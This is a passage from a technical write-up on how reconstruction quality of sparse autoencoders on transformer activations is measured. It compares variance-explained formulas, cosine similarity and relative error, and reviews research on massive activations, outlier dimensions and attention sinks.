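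The equal weights make the score depend on the choice of axes. Suppose the activations in the twenty-token example have two coordinates. The distant tokens lie on the first axis and the ordinary ones on the second, nine on each side of the mean, and every error points along its token's own axis. The first coordinate has an FVU of $2/2000$, or 0.1 percent, and the second has an FVU of $5.4/18$, or 30 percent, so the average is 15 percent. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each new coordinate half of the total variance and half of the total squared error, so both FVUs and their average become 0.37 percent. The pooled and per-token formulas use only the lengths of vectors, so rotating the axes doesn't change their results.

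This matters less for the neurons inside an MLP layer, where the model applies its nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which gives each axis its own meaning. No such function acts directly on the residual stream, so its axes are mostly arbitrary, although the normalization layers scale each coordinate separately.

A coordinate that hardly varies can inflate the per-coordinate average, just as a token near the mean can inflate the per-token average. If one of 768 coordinates has a variance of 0.001 and a mean squared error of 0.1, its FVU is 100, and it alone adds about 0.13 to the average FVU.

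### Constant errors and the missing mean

Some papers, including *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, divide the variance of the error vector by the variance of the activation. Writing $\bar{e}$ for the mean error vector, the relation to the mean squared error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert e_i \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert e_i - \bar{e} \rVert^2 + \lVert \bar{e} \rVert^2 .$$

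The error-variance formula keeps only the first term on the right, so it leaves out any error that is the same on every token. If an SAE's reconstruction is always the activation plus a fixed vector of squared length 10, and the activations have a variance of 100, the pooled FVU is 10 percent and the error-variance ratio is zero. The variance explained is therefore never lower with this formula than with the pooled one, though it can still be negative if the errors vary more than the activations. Scikit-learn has separate functions for the two conventions, and according to its documentation, the explained-variance one doesn't account for a systematic offset in the predictions.

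On the training text the difference should usually be small. When the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ appears only in the decoder, the gradient of the squared error with respect to it is proportional to the mean error, so training pushes the mean error towards zero. A constant error can return when researchers apply the SAE to another kind of text or to a fine-tuned version of the model, because the mean activation may have shifted. The formula then does not count this error, which a test on new data ought to detect.

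The last formula divides by the total squared length of the activations without subtracting the mean:

$$\frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i \rVert^2}$$

This ratio compares the SAE with a baseline that returns zeros instead of the mean. Its denominator, the total squared length of the activations, includes their shared offset, so the ratio is never larger than the pooled FVU, and a large offset makes it much smaller. Rotating the axes doesn't change the ratio, but adding the same vector to all activations and reconstructions does. Variance explained computed this way is negative only if the SAE does worse than returning zeros. Computing the ratio for each token and then averaging gives another variant, which is unstable for activations near zero instead of activations near the mean.

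| Formula | Divides by | One extreme case can make it very large | Changes when the axes rotate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled FVU | Total squared distance from the mean | No, unless nearly all activations are identical | No |
| Per-token-averaged FVU | Each token's squared distance from the mean | Yes, a token near the mean | No |
| Per-coordinate average | Each coordinate's variance | Yes, a coordinate that hardly varies | Yes |
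| Error-variance ratio | Total variance of the activations | No, unless nearly all activations are identical | No |
| Uncentered ratio | Total squared length | No, unless nearly all activations are zero | No |

The third column concerns small denominators only. A huge error on a single token can of course raise any of these scores.

### A clustering result that changed with the formula

The experiment that led Heimersheim to the two formulas shows how much the choice between them can matter. He wanted to know whether a high variance explained is evidence that activations are sums of a few sparse directions, as the superposition hypothesis says. He compared SAEs with K-means clustering, which divides the activations into a fixed number of groups and replaces each activation with the centre of its group. This resembles an SAE with one active direction per token. If clustering did as well as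 SAEs, the high scores might show only that activations form clusters.

He ran the clustering on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations, using 4,096 and 16,384 clusters to match the dictionary sizes of the available SAEs. At first he reported that clustering explained up to 90 percent of the variance and that only SAEs with an L0 above 100 matched it. But he had taken the SAE scores from Neuronpedia, which used the per-token average, and had computed the clustering scores with a pooled formula that didn't subtract the mean.

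Josh Engels, who co-wrote the SAE "dark matter" study, replied that clustering explained only 60 percent of the variance in his own attempt, but 72 percent when he used Heimersheim's formula. Heimersheim then corrected the post, saying that his major mistake was mixing formulas and that the missing mean was a minor one. With one consistent formula, clustering explained 72 to 87 percent, about as much as the simplest SAEs but less than the better ones, which often exceed 90 percent. He now considered the result evidence neither for nor against SAEs.

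His logs give both versions of the clustering scores, so the effect of the mean can be separated from everything else:

| Layer | Clusters | Explained, mean not subtracted | Explained, mean subtracted | Ratio of unexplained fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | 88.9% | 85.7% | 1.29 |
| 3 | 16,384 | 90.2% | 87.4% | 1.29 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 80.4% | 72.0% | 1.43 |
| 4 | 16,384 | 82.6% | 75.1% | 1.43 |

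The last column, calculated from the logged scores, is constant within each layer, as the algebra predicts. Subtracting the mean changes only the denominator, which depends on the activations and not on the reconstruction. The ratios imply that the shared offset makes up about 22 percent of the mean squared length at layer 3 and 30 percent at layer 4. Engels's two figures, 40 and 28 percent unexplained, also differ by a factor of 1.43. These offsets are modest compared with the example in the opening section, where the offset is 90 percent of the squared length and omitting the mean subtraction divides the unexplained fraction by ten.

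The corrected comparison is still limited. StefanHex called it a weekend experiment and suspected that the SAEs were weak. Another commenter got about 87 percent from clustering on GPT-2, compared with about 95 percent for an SAE with 32 active directions. A tentative run on random data gave 70 to 85 percent, although he warned readers not to trust it before he had checked the code. If it holds up, activations need very little structure to give a score in that range, whichever formula is used.

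### Conventions in published work

Even when two papers use the same formula, they may apply it to different vectors. Gao and colleagues report the pooled FVU, but they first subtract from each vector the average of its own coordinates and rescale the result to length 1. This average differs from the mean $\bar{x}$ over tokens, although papers often call both "the mean". After the rescaling, no vector can lie at a squared distance of more than 4 from the mean over tokens, so very long activations lose their influence on the score. Their released code contains another version, which divides each token's squared error by that token's squared length and averages the results.

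| Source | Formula | Mean over tokens subtracted | Vectors and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, paper | Pooled | Yes | Each vector rescaled to length 1; 64-token texts |
| Gao and colleagues, released code | Per-token average, divided by squared length | No | As supplied to the function |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Pooled | Yes | Start, end and padding tokens left out |
| *Gemma Scope* | Pooled | Yes | Start, end and padding tokens left out; 1,024-token texts |
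| SAEBench, when Heimersheim examined it | Per-token average | Yes | OpenWebText, a collection of web pages; 128-token texts |
| Heimersheim, first clustering scores | Pooled, divided by squared length | No | OpenWebText; 128-token texts |

Leaving out special tokens looks like a technicality, but in many models the first token of a text has an activation far longer than all the others. Whether it counts, and how often it occurs, can then decide the pooled score. Suppose the first token lies at a squared distance of 1,000 from the mean and every other token at a squared distance of 1, with the same squared errors as before (1 for the first token and 0.3 for the others). Ignoring the small shift that the first tokens cause in the mean, the scores are:

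| Tokens in each text | Pooled FVU | Per-token-averaged FVU |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.9% | 29.5% |
| 128 | 3.5% | 29.8% |
| 1,024 | 15.2% | 30.0% |
| Any length, first token left out | 30.0% | 30.0% |

The SAE makes the same errors in every row. Cutting the evaluation text into shorter pieces raises the share of first tokens and lowers the pooled FVU by a factor of eight between the third row and the first. The per-token average hardly changes, which is the best argument for using it. Researchers who prefer the pooled FVU can get the same stability by leaving out the first token, provided that other extreme activations are also rare or excluded. Delisle and Tan measured how much excluding extreme activations changes the score in real models. Since the result depends on which tokens count as extreme, a pooled score is reproducible only if the paper states the formula, the exclusion rule and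 the length of the texts.

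## Cosine similarity and relative error as measures of reconstruction

A few very long activations can decide a pooled score, and the usual way to prevent this is to measure each token's error against that token's own length. Relative error does so directly, by dividing the length of the error vector by the length of the activation. Cosine similarity compares directions only. It is 1 when the reconstruction points the same way as the activation and 0 when the two are at right angles:

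$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}, \qquad c = \frac{x\cdot\hat x}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert\hat x\rVert}$$

Researchers compute cosine similarity and relative error for each token and then average over tokens. Averaging the squared relative error gives the uncentered per-token formula in the code that Gao and colleagues released.

### How cosine, length and error are related

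Let $r$ be the length of the reconstruction divided by the length of the activation. Expanding the squared length of $x - \hat x$ and dividing by $\lVert x\rVert^2$ gives

$$\frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc = (1-c^2) + (r-c)^2 .$$

The term $1-c^2$ depends only on the direction of the reconstruction, and $(r-c)^2$ is the extra error from giving it the wrong length. The best length is $r = c$, not $r = 1$. If a reconstruction points slightly the wrong way, squared error is lowest when it is a little shorter than the activation. At that length the cosine alone fixes the error:

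| Cosine | Angle | Squared length lost at the best length | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 37° | 36% | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 19% | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 10% | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 2% | 0.14 |
| 0.999 | 3° | 0.2% | 0.04 |

A reconstruction with a cosine of 0.9 leaves at least 19 percent of the activation's squared length unreconstructed. When the cosine is near 1, this minimum share is about twice the difference between the cosine and 1, so rounding cosines to two decimals can obscure large relative differences in error between good dictionaries.

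### What ignoring scale gains and loses

Multiplying an activation and its reconstruction by the same number changes neither measure, so tokens with long activations count as much as tokens with short ones. In the earlier example of 18 ordinary tokens and 2 distant ones, the pooled formula gave 99.6 percent of variance explained. If the mean lies at the origin and every reconstruction has its best length, the cosines are 0.84 for the ordinary tokens and above 0.999 for the distant ones, with an average of 0.85. Scores are also on the same scale for layers whose activations differ in length by a factor of ten. One activation near zero can ruin the average relative error but not the average cosine, because cosine can't go below −1.

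Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on the reconstruction's length, so it misses shrinkage, the tendency of SAEs with an L1 penalty to make their coefficients too small. Suppose an activation is $a$ times a single dictionary direction of length 1. The SAE's loss is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, where $f$ is the coefficient and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, and it is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 2$, an activation of length 10 gets a reconstruction of length 9, and one of length 2 gets a reconstruction of length 1. In the second case, the squared error is a quarter of the activation's squared length, but the cosine similarity is still 1.

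When several directions are active, shrinkage also lowers the cosine similarity, because the penalty takes the same amount from each coefficient instead of the same proportion. For example, two perpendicular directions with strengths 10 and 2 are reconstructed with strengths 9 and 1, which tilts the reconstruction towards the stronger one. The squared relative error is 1.9 percent, of which 0.75 percentage points come from the change in direction and 1.2 from the change in length. Scaling up the whole reconstruction by one factor would remove only the error from the change in length.

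*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) measures shrinkage with a score that is 1 for reconstructions of unbiased length and lower for shrunken ones. Ordinary SAEs scored below 1, and their scores fell as the sparsity penalty grew. The paper's gated SAEs, which use the penalty only to decide which directions are active, scored about 1. The paper also takes a finished ordinary SAE for a one-layer model, freezes its directions, and trains a new scale and offset for each coefficient. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap in the model's cross-entropy between the ordinary and gated SAEs. Most of the gap therefore came from the choice of directions, which is some reassurance for people who report only cosine similarity, since it ignores length.

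*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports average length ratios of 0.98, 0.92 and 0.91 for ordinary L1 SAEs at layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small. At the first position, where activations are far longer, the ratio was 1.00 at all three layers. A penalty that subtracts a fixed amount from each coefficient would produce this pattern, since a fixed amount is a tiny fraction of a very long vector. But the ratio at the other positions would be below 1 even without shrinkage, because the length that minimizes squared error is $c$ times the activation's length.

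Whether a wrong length matters depends on what the model does next. When the residual stream is shorter, what later sublayers add has more relative weight. For example, an output of length 10 is a tenth of a stream of length 100 but a fifth of one shrunk to 50. Braun and colleagues make this point about their SAEs trained to match the model's output. Those SAEs' reconstructions at layer 6 averaged only 0.31 of the original length, yet they raised cross-entropy no more than the ordinary SAE they were matched with. So a model can tolerate a great deal of shrinkage. But length can't be completely ignored, at least inside the SAE. When the encoder in *Size Doesn't Matter* scored features by cosine alone, training collapsed.

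### The shared offset

Cosine similarity and relative error are both measured from the origin, so a reconstruction scores better on them just by reproducing the offset that all activations share. Suppose the dataset mean has squared length 9 and each activation differs from it by an orthogonal vector of squared length 1. An SAE that returns the mean for every token explains none of the variance, but it has a cosine similarity of $3/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.95, and a squared relative error of 10 percent. An SAE that recovers half of the variance has a cosine similarity of 0.975. Cosine similarity therefore rises only from 0.95 to 1 between a useless reconstruction and a perfect one.

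If the offset accounts for a share $s$ of the activations' squared length, always returning the mean gives a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{s}$. The clustering results on Pythia-70M implied shares of about 22 and 30 percent at layers 3 and 4, so always returning the mean would score roughly 0.47 and 0.55. The lowest meaningful score therefore differs between layers, even though cosine similarity is supposed to make layers comparable.

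Subtracting the dataset mean from both vectors first removes this credit. A constant output equal to the mean then becomes the zero vector, whose cosine is undefined. Centering also leaves tokens near the mean with short vectors, so their cosines can be erratic, although they remain bounded.

### A few coordinates can decide a cosine

Even when all tokens count equally, the directions within a token do not, because each coordinate still counts in proportion to its size. Linguists ran into this problem before SAEs were used on language models, when they compared the activations of different words by cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine between two activations $u$ and $v$ into one contribution per coordinate, $u_i v_i / (\lVert u\rVert \lVert v\rVert)$, and averaged the contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They did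 this for four language models with 768 coordinates each: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet.

One to five coordinates dominated the average cosine in the later layers of every model. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied more than 99 percent of it. In XLNet's final layer, the top coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Given these figures, a vector with 180 in that coordinate and zero everywhere else would have a cosine of about 0.99 with a typical activation.

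A large constant coordinate might only add the same amount to every cosine. To check, they removed the top coordinates and measured how well cosines computed from the remaining coordinates predicted the original ones. In XLNet's final layer, the new cosines explained 3 percent of the variation in the originals after one coordinate was removed. In GPT-2's final layer, they explained 23 percent after three were removed. For word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the figure stayed at 99 percent. The dominant coordinates responded mainly to full stops and to the first position in the text.

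Timkey and van Schijndel then set single coordinates to zero in the last four layers and used KL divergence to measure how much the predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated the cosine hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT, and a dominant coordinate often mattered more than an ordinary one, but not in proportion to its share of the cosine.

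Subtracting the mean brought cosines closer to human judgments of word similarity in most models. It did not help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also vary widely from token to token. Subtracting the mean and then dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation worked best overall.

These experiments used small models and compared pairs of words, not activations with their reconstructions. Later work on SAEs supports the main observation but describes it in terms of directions instead of coordinates. Braun and colleagues found that PC1 at layer 10 of GPT-2 small is almost exactly the direction of the first token's outlying activation, which agrees with the 2021 result about the first position. Delisle and Tan found the same kind of concentration in much newer models such as Qwen-2.5-7B. An SAE can therefore get a high cosine similarity, as well as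 a low FVU, by reproducing one direction.

### Cosine beside normalized error in published results

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report a cosine next to a normalized squared error, mostly for SAEs on image encoders. The identity implies that the normalized error should be close to $1-c^2$ if the reconstructions have the best length, both scores use the same centering, and all tokens count equally. Using the average cosine for $c$ slightly overstates the expected error when cosines vary between tokens.

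*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) compares six SAE designs with 64 active directions on two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, and on image tokens inside Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, compared several designs on CLIP. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) covers twelve image encoders, and Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, trained six SAEs on another, DINOv3. The last column here is calculated from the published cosines:

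| Source | Activations and SAE | Normalized error | Cosine | $1-c^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* | CLIP, TopK | 0.110 | 0.944 | 0.109 |
| *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* | Gemma 4, H-SAE | 0.217 | 0.945 | 0.107 |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues | CLIP, ReLU, $\lambda = 0.03$ | 0.154 | 0.936 | 0.124 |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues | CLIP, TopK, $k = 64$ | 0.138 | 0.930 | 0.135 |
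| *Beyond Semantics* | DINOv2-B | 0.039 | 0.911 | 0.170 |
| *Beyond Semantics* | DeiT3-S | 0.123 | 0.941 | 0.115 |
| Zhang and colleagues | DINOv3, ReLU, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Zhang and colleagues | DINOv3, TopK, $k = 32$ | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.08 |

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, the FVU is within 0.004 of $1-c^2$ in 17 of the 18 combinations of design and model, so the cosine adds almost no information in those cases. Both scores rank the six designs identically on CLIP and on DINOv2. The exception is H-SAE, a two-level design without bias terms, which has the best cosine and the worst FVU of the six on Gemma 4. If the length of its reconstructions alone explains the mismatch, the identity gives a length ratio near 0.61 or 1.28. The mismatch may also come from the formulas, since this FVU subtracts from each vector the average of its own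 coordinates and an ordinary cosine does not. Publishing the length ratio would help distinguish these explanations.

Cosine and FVU also rank the two SAEs from Zaigrajew and colleagues in opposite orders, with the ReLU SAE better on cosine and the TopK SAE better on FVU. The ReLU SAE's FVU exceeds $1-c^2$ by 0.030, compared with 0.003 for TopK. Shrinkage would produce this pattern if the ReLU SAE's reconstructions were about three quarters as long as the activations. But the differences between the two SAEs are smaller than the reported spread, so the reversal may be noise. The paper's best SAEs all have a cosine of 0.999, while their FVUs range from 0.003 to less than 0.001.

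FVU and cosine similarity disagree more when they are used to compare models. Among the twelve encoders in *Beyond Semantics*, DINOv2-B has the second-lowest FVU but ranks tenth by cosine, while DeiT3-S ranks ninth by FVU and second by cosine. This is probably because the SAE for DINOv2-B reconstructs the outlying tokens almost perfectly, with a cosine of 0.999, and these long tokens carry much more weight in a pooled FVU than in an average cosine. The SAE for DeiT3-S reconstructs the outlying tokens only slightly better than the rest, so its FVU doesn't benefit in the same way.

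The DINOv3 results appear to show the offset problem. The normalized error is three to four times $1-c^2$ for all six SAEs, including the TopK ones, which have no L1 penalty to shrink their reconstructions. An offset holding roughly 70 to 75 percent of the squared length would explain this, and the mean alone would then have a cosine of about 0.85. The weakest SAE, with about seven active directions per token, has a cosine of 0.91, but it leaves 60 percent of the variance unexplained, and replacing the activation with its reconstruction lowers a classifier's accuracy by 51 percentage points. Four of the other five have a cosine of 0.96, although their normalized errors range from 0.26 to 0.32.

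## Massive activations, outlier dimensions and token norms in transformers

Most large language models produce a few activation values that are thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Under their loose definition, one coordinate of one token's activation qualifies if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median for the text at that layer. A few of these values can account for most of the variance in the denominator of the FVU. Whether an error metric may discount them depends on what they do in the model, which researchers have studied without using SAEs.

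### Size and location

Massive activations are extremely rare. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short text, a middle layer produces about 40,000 activation values, and at most four of them are massive. They occur in the same few coordinates whatever the text.

| Model | Two largest values | Median | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | First token; first full stop or newline |
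| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | First token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | First token; punctuation; some words such as "and" and "of" |

The largest massive activations in LLaMA2-70B exceed 15,000. In GPT-2, as in LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has massive activations, while Mistral-7B and Phi-2 resemble Mixtral in which tokens have them. Sun and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model for chat mostly leaves the values and their positions unchanged.

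In the LLaMA2 models, massive activations appear within a single layer (layer 2 in the 7B model and layer 4 in the 13B model), and their values then stay almost constant until the last few layers. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that they build up more gradually in Phi-2 and OPT. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that their direction is stable once they form.

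### How a token acquires them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the values in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early MLP sublayers. For the affected tokens, each extreme output coordinate $k$ of such a sublayer is approximately

$$\lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2,$$

where $h$ is the normalized activation, $s$ is a fixed direction, and $\lambda_k$ is a very large constant. The output grows with the square of the alignment between $h$ and $s$, so most tokens get almost nothing and a few get an enormous value. All the extreme coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they rise together in fixed proportions. The LLaMA2-7B measurements agree with this: the two largest values have a ratio of 1.69, and the next two, 802 and 477, have a ratio of 1.68. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, go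 further and find that a single input coordinate, fixed for each model, controls whether the MLP produces massive activations.

The first token aligns with $s$ because it has no earlier tokens to attend to, so each attention sublayer applies the same linear map to it in every text. In each of seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98 percent of vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed at the first position, but few did so at later positions. Full stops and newlines can behave similarly because they attend unusually strongly to themselves in early attention heads.

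Near the end of the network, one or more sublayers cancel the massive activations by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the second layer adds the massive activations and the 31st removes them. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the seventh adds them and the last two remove them.

### Token norms across depth

The norm (length) of a token's activation also changes with depth. Sun and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Heimersheim and Alex Turner that the first token's norm in GPT-2 grows much faster than those of other tokens. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) followed six models layer by layer on 7,500 school mathematics problems. The first token's norm jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually within the first six layers. In a given model, the jump happened at the same layer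 for every input, such as layer 5 in Pythia-410M.

The other tokens' average norm starts to rise about 40 to 60 percent of the way through the network and rises sharply near the end, so the ratio of the first token's norm to theirs falls from over 1,000 to under 10. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* attributes the return to ordinary magnitudes to late cancellation, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that growth in the other tokens accounts for much of the narrowing. In Gemma 7B, the gap forms differently. All tokens start with large norms, and the middle layers shrink every token except the first.

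This ratio determines how lopsided the activations are. In the earlier example of one distant token among 1,000, a distance 100 times that of the others gave a single direction at least 91 percent of the variance. If the distance were only 10 times that of the others, the guaranteed share would be 9 percent. PC1 can therefore be far less dominant near the output than at a middle layer, which makes variance explained hard to compare across these layers.

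### Attention sinks and the effect of removal

For each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and these weights must add up to 1. This holds even when none of those tokens is useful to the head, in which case it often puts most of the weight on the first token. Researchers call a token that attracts weight this way an attention sink.

Massive activations make a token easy for an attention head to pick out, because they raise the normalization divisor and shrink the token's other coordinates almost to zero. If a LLaMA2-7B token has the two largest values in the table, the divisor is about 48, so an ordinary coordinate of 0.4 enters the next sublayer as 0.008. After normalization, all tokens with massive activations have nearly the same vector, whatever the word, and a head can learn to direct attention to them that it doesn't need elsewhere. The head's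 output from these tokens is also nearly constant, so it adds almost the same vector to every token. Sun and colleagues compare this to a bias, a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input.

They tested this by changing the values at the layer where those values first appear and letting the rest of the model run normally. Perplexity here is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and accuracy is the average over five question-answering tests.

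| Intervention | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Massive activations set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Massive activations set to their average values | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

In LLaMA2-7B, the intervention changed only four numbers, and setting four median-sized values to zero did no damage. The model therefore depends on the presence of the massive activations but makes almost no use of how they vary between texts.

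Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented massive activations from forming in LLaMA3 8B by deleting the first layer's MLP output for the first token only. Before the change, 85 to 100 percent of the heads gave the first token at least 30 percent of their attention on average. Afterward, the first token's norm stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms, and no attention sinks formed at any depth. In some models, however, sinks remained after this kind of intervention.

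### Training models without them

A model that fails when its massive activations are removed might not have needed them if it had been trained differently. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model in which every attention head had an extra learned key and value as a bias, which gave the head a place to send spare attention. The model performed as well as the standard one and developed no massive activations. Three other ways of adding a bias did not prevent massive activations.

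*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* repeats this kind of test at a larger scale, on 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models, most of them trained on 100 billion tokens. The sink ratio measures how many attention heads concentrate on a sink token.

| Change to the model or training | Perplexity | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| No weight decay (the usual pull of weights towards zero) | 10.4 | 12,275 | 33.8% |
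| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 1,848 | 63.3% |
| Extra normalization of each sublayer's output | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7% |
| A gate on each attention head, controlled by the current activation | 10.1 | 186 | 6.4% |

The extra normalization shrinks the extreme values but keeps the sinks, so sinks don't require massive activations. Gating removes most of both. The size of the values also has little to do with how well the model predicts text. Training without weight decay made the largest activation 3.2 times as large, but the model was slightly worse. That activation's contribution to the variance would grow about tenfold, so an error metric weighted by variance would give that direction about ten times the weight.

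### Outlier dimensions

An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is large on many tokens, whereas a massive activation is a single value on one token. Sun and colleagues used an earlier definition of outlier dimensions, which requires a magnitude above 6 on a sizeable share of layers and tokens. They found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which held massive activations.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median absolute value over 50,000 passages was among the top 1 percent of all values in that layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers, out of several thousand coordinates. Most were not outliers in earlier layers.

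Setting the outlier dimensions to zero lowered next-token accuracy from 49.9 to 32.2 percent in Qwen-14B and from 43.0 to 34.3 percent in Pythia-12B, while removing as many random dimensions changed it by no more than 0.1 percentage points. In five of the eight models, the outlier dimensions raise the scores of common words such as "the", "and" and "in", largely regardless of context. The other dimensions must outweigh them when a rarer word fits better. When all dimensions except the outliers were set to zero, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. The remaining three models did not show this pattern, and in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, removing the outlier dimensions hardly mattered.

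Massive activations and outlier dimensions affect the FVU differently because the FVU subtracts the mean. Suppose a coordinate is 2,600 on one token in 1,024 and zero elsewhere. Its mean square is about 6,600, and subtracting the mean lowers this by only 0.1 percent. An outlier dimension with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 has a mean square of 104 but a variance of only 4. Some outlier dimensions affect the score more because they vary a great deal between tokens, as Timkey and van Schijndel found in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

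### High-norm patches and register tokens in vision transformers

Vision transformers process each patch of an image as a token. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, again in fixed coordinates, but on patches whose position varied from image to image. The activations appeared later in the network than in language models. The smallest DINOv2 model had none, and neither did the base and large versions of MAE, an image model trained to fill in missing patches. The large MAE did have a coordinate that was large on every patch, which is closer to an outlier dimension.

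Darcet and colleagues had earlier described the same phenomenon in terms of norms. About 2 percent of DINOv2's patch tokens have much larger norms than the rest, and these tend to lie in uninformative background areas. They added register tokens, extra inputs that correspond to no part of the image, so that the model could use these instead of patches for internal computation. Registers largely removed the high-norm patches and made attention maps smoother. In the giant DINOv2 model with registers, Sun and colleagues found massive activations only on one of the four registers, so the extreme values had moved rather than disappeared.

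They argue that registers, too, work as constants. They replaced all the register activations at every layer with averages over 10,000 images, and classification accuracy stayed at 87.0 percent in the giant model and fell from 81.9 to 81.7 percent in the small one. However, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* that replacing one register in the small model with its average changed the cosine similarity of the model's representations by about 0.01, but replacing a second lowered it by about 0.50. The two experiments measure different outcomes, and a representation may change a lot without changing the predicted class.

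Varma and colleagues' method of choosing high-norm patches also has a problem. They took the 2.37 percent of patches with the highest norms at one layer of the small DINOv2 model, the size in which the 2024 study found no massive activations. A fixed percentage selects some patches in any model, even if none are extreme.

### What an error metric may discount

The best argument for discounting massive activations comes from experiments that replace them with their averages. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest values have standard deviations of 141 and 83 across texts, so this replacement adds an expected squared error of about 27,000 on the token where they occur, without measurably damaging the model. Deleting an ordinary token's activations entirely would probably add only about a thousand, since most of its 4,096 coordinates have magnitudes below 0.6.

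The score should still include these tokens, because a reconstruction that drops their massive activations could ruin the model's output and still score well on the other tokens. Moderate errors in the size of these activations may matter too. The late sublayers that cancel them take normalized activations as input, so they would presumably subtract almost the full amount even if the reconstruction were 10 percent too small. In LLaMA2-7B, that would leave an error of about 260 on the token.

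These studies show that a few tokens and coordinates hold most of the variance in many models. They don't show how an SAE trained on such activations divides its error between the extreme values and everything else, or how many of its active directions it uses to reconstruct the extreme values. A rule for excluding extreme tokens that works for one model can also fail on another. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position, PC1's share of the variance fell from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was still 99.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B.

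## Variance explained after the dominant direction is removed

Delisle and Tan measured how much reconstruction error a dominant PC1 hides, both in SAEs they trained and in dictionaries that other groups had released. Their own SAEs left 11 to 33 percent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, compared with 0.04 to 7 percent of the total variance. The gap was much smaller in most released dictionaries, because their developers normalized the activations or left out the most extreme tokens.

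They used ten models: GPT-2, four Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, Gemma-2 2B and 9B, and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each model they recorded the residual stream after the middle layer on five million tokens of WikiText, cutting off every passage at 128 tokens. They then trained TopK SAEs with 64 active directions and four times as many directions as the residual stream has coordinates. Training took 20,000 steps of 4,096 activations, so each activation came up about 16 times.

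Content FVU is the pooled formula with PC1 projected out of both the errors and the activations:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert P_\perp (x_i-\hat x_i)\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert P_\perp (x_i-\bar x)\rVert^2}, \qquad P_\perp = I - v_1 v_1^\top$$

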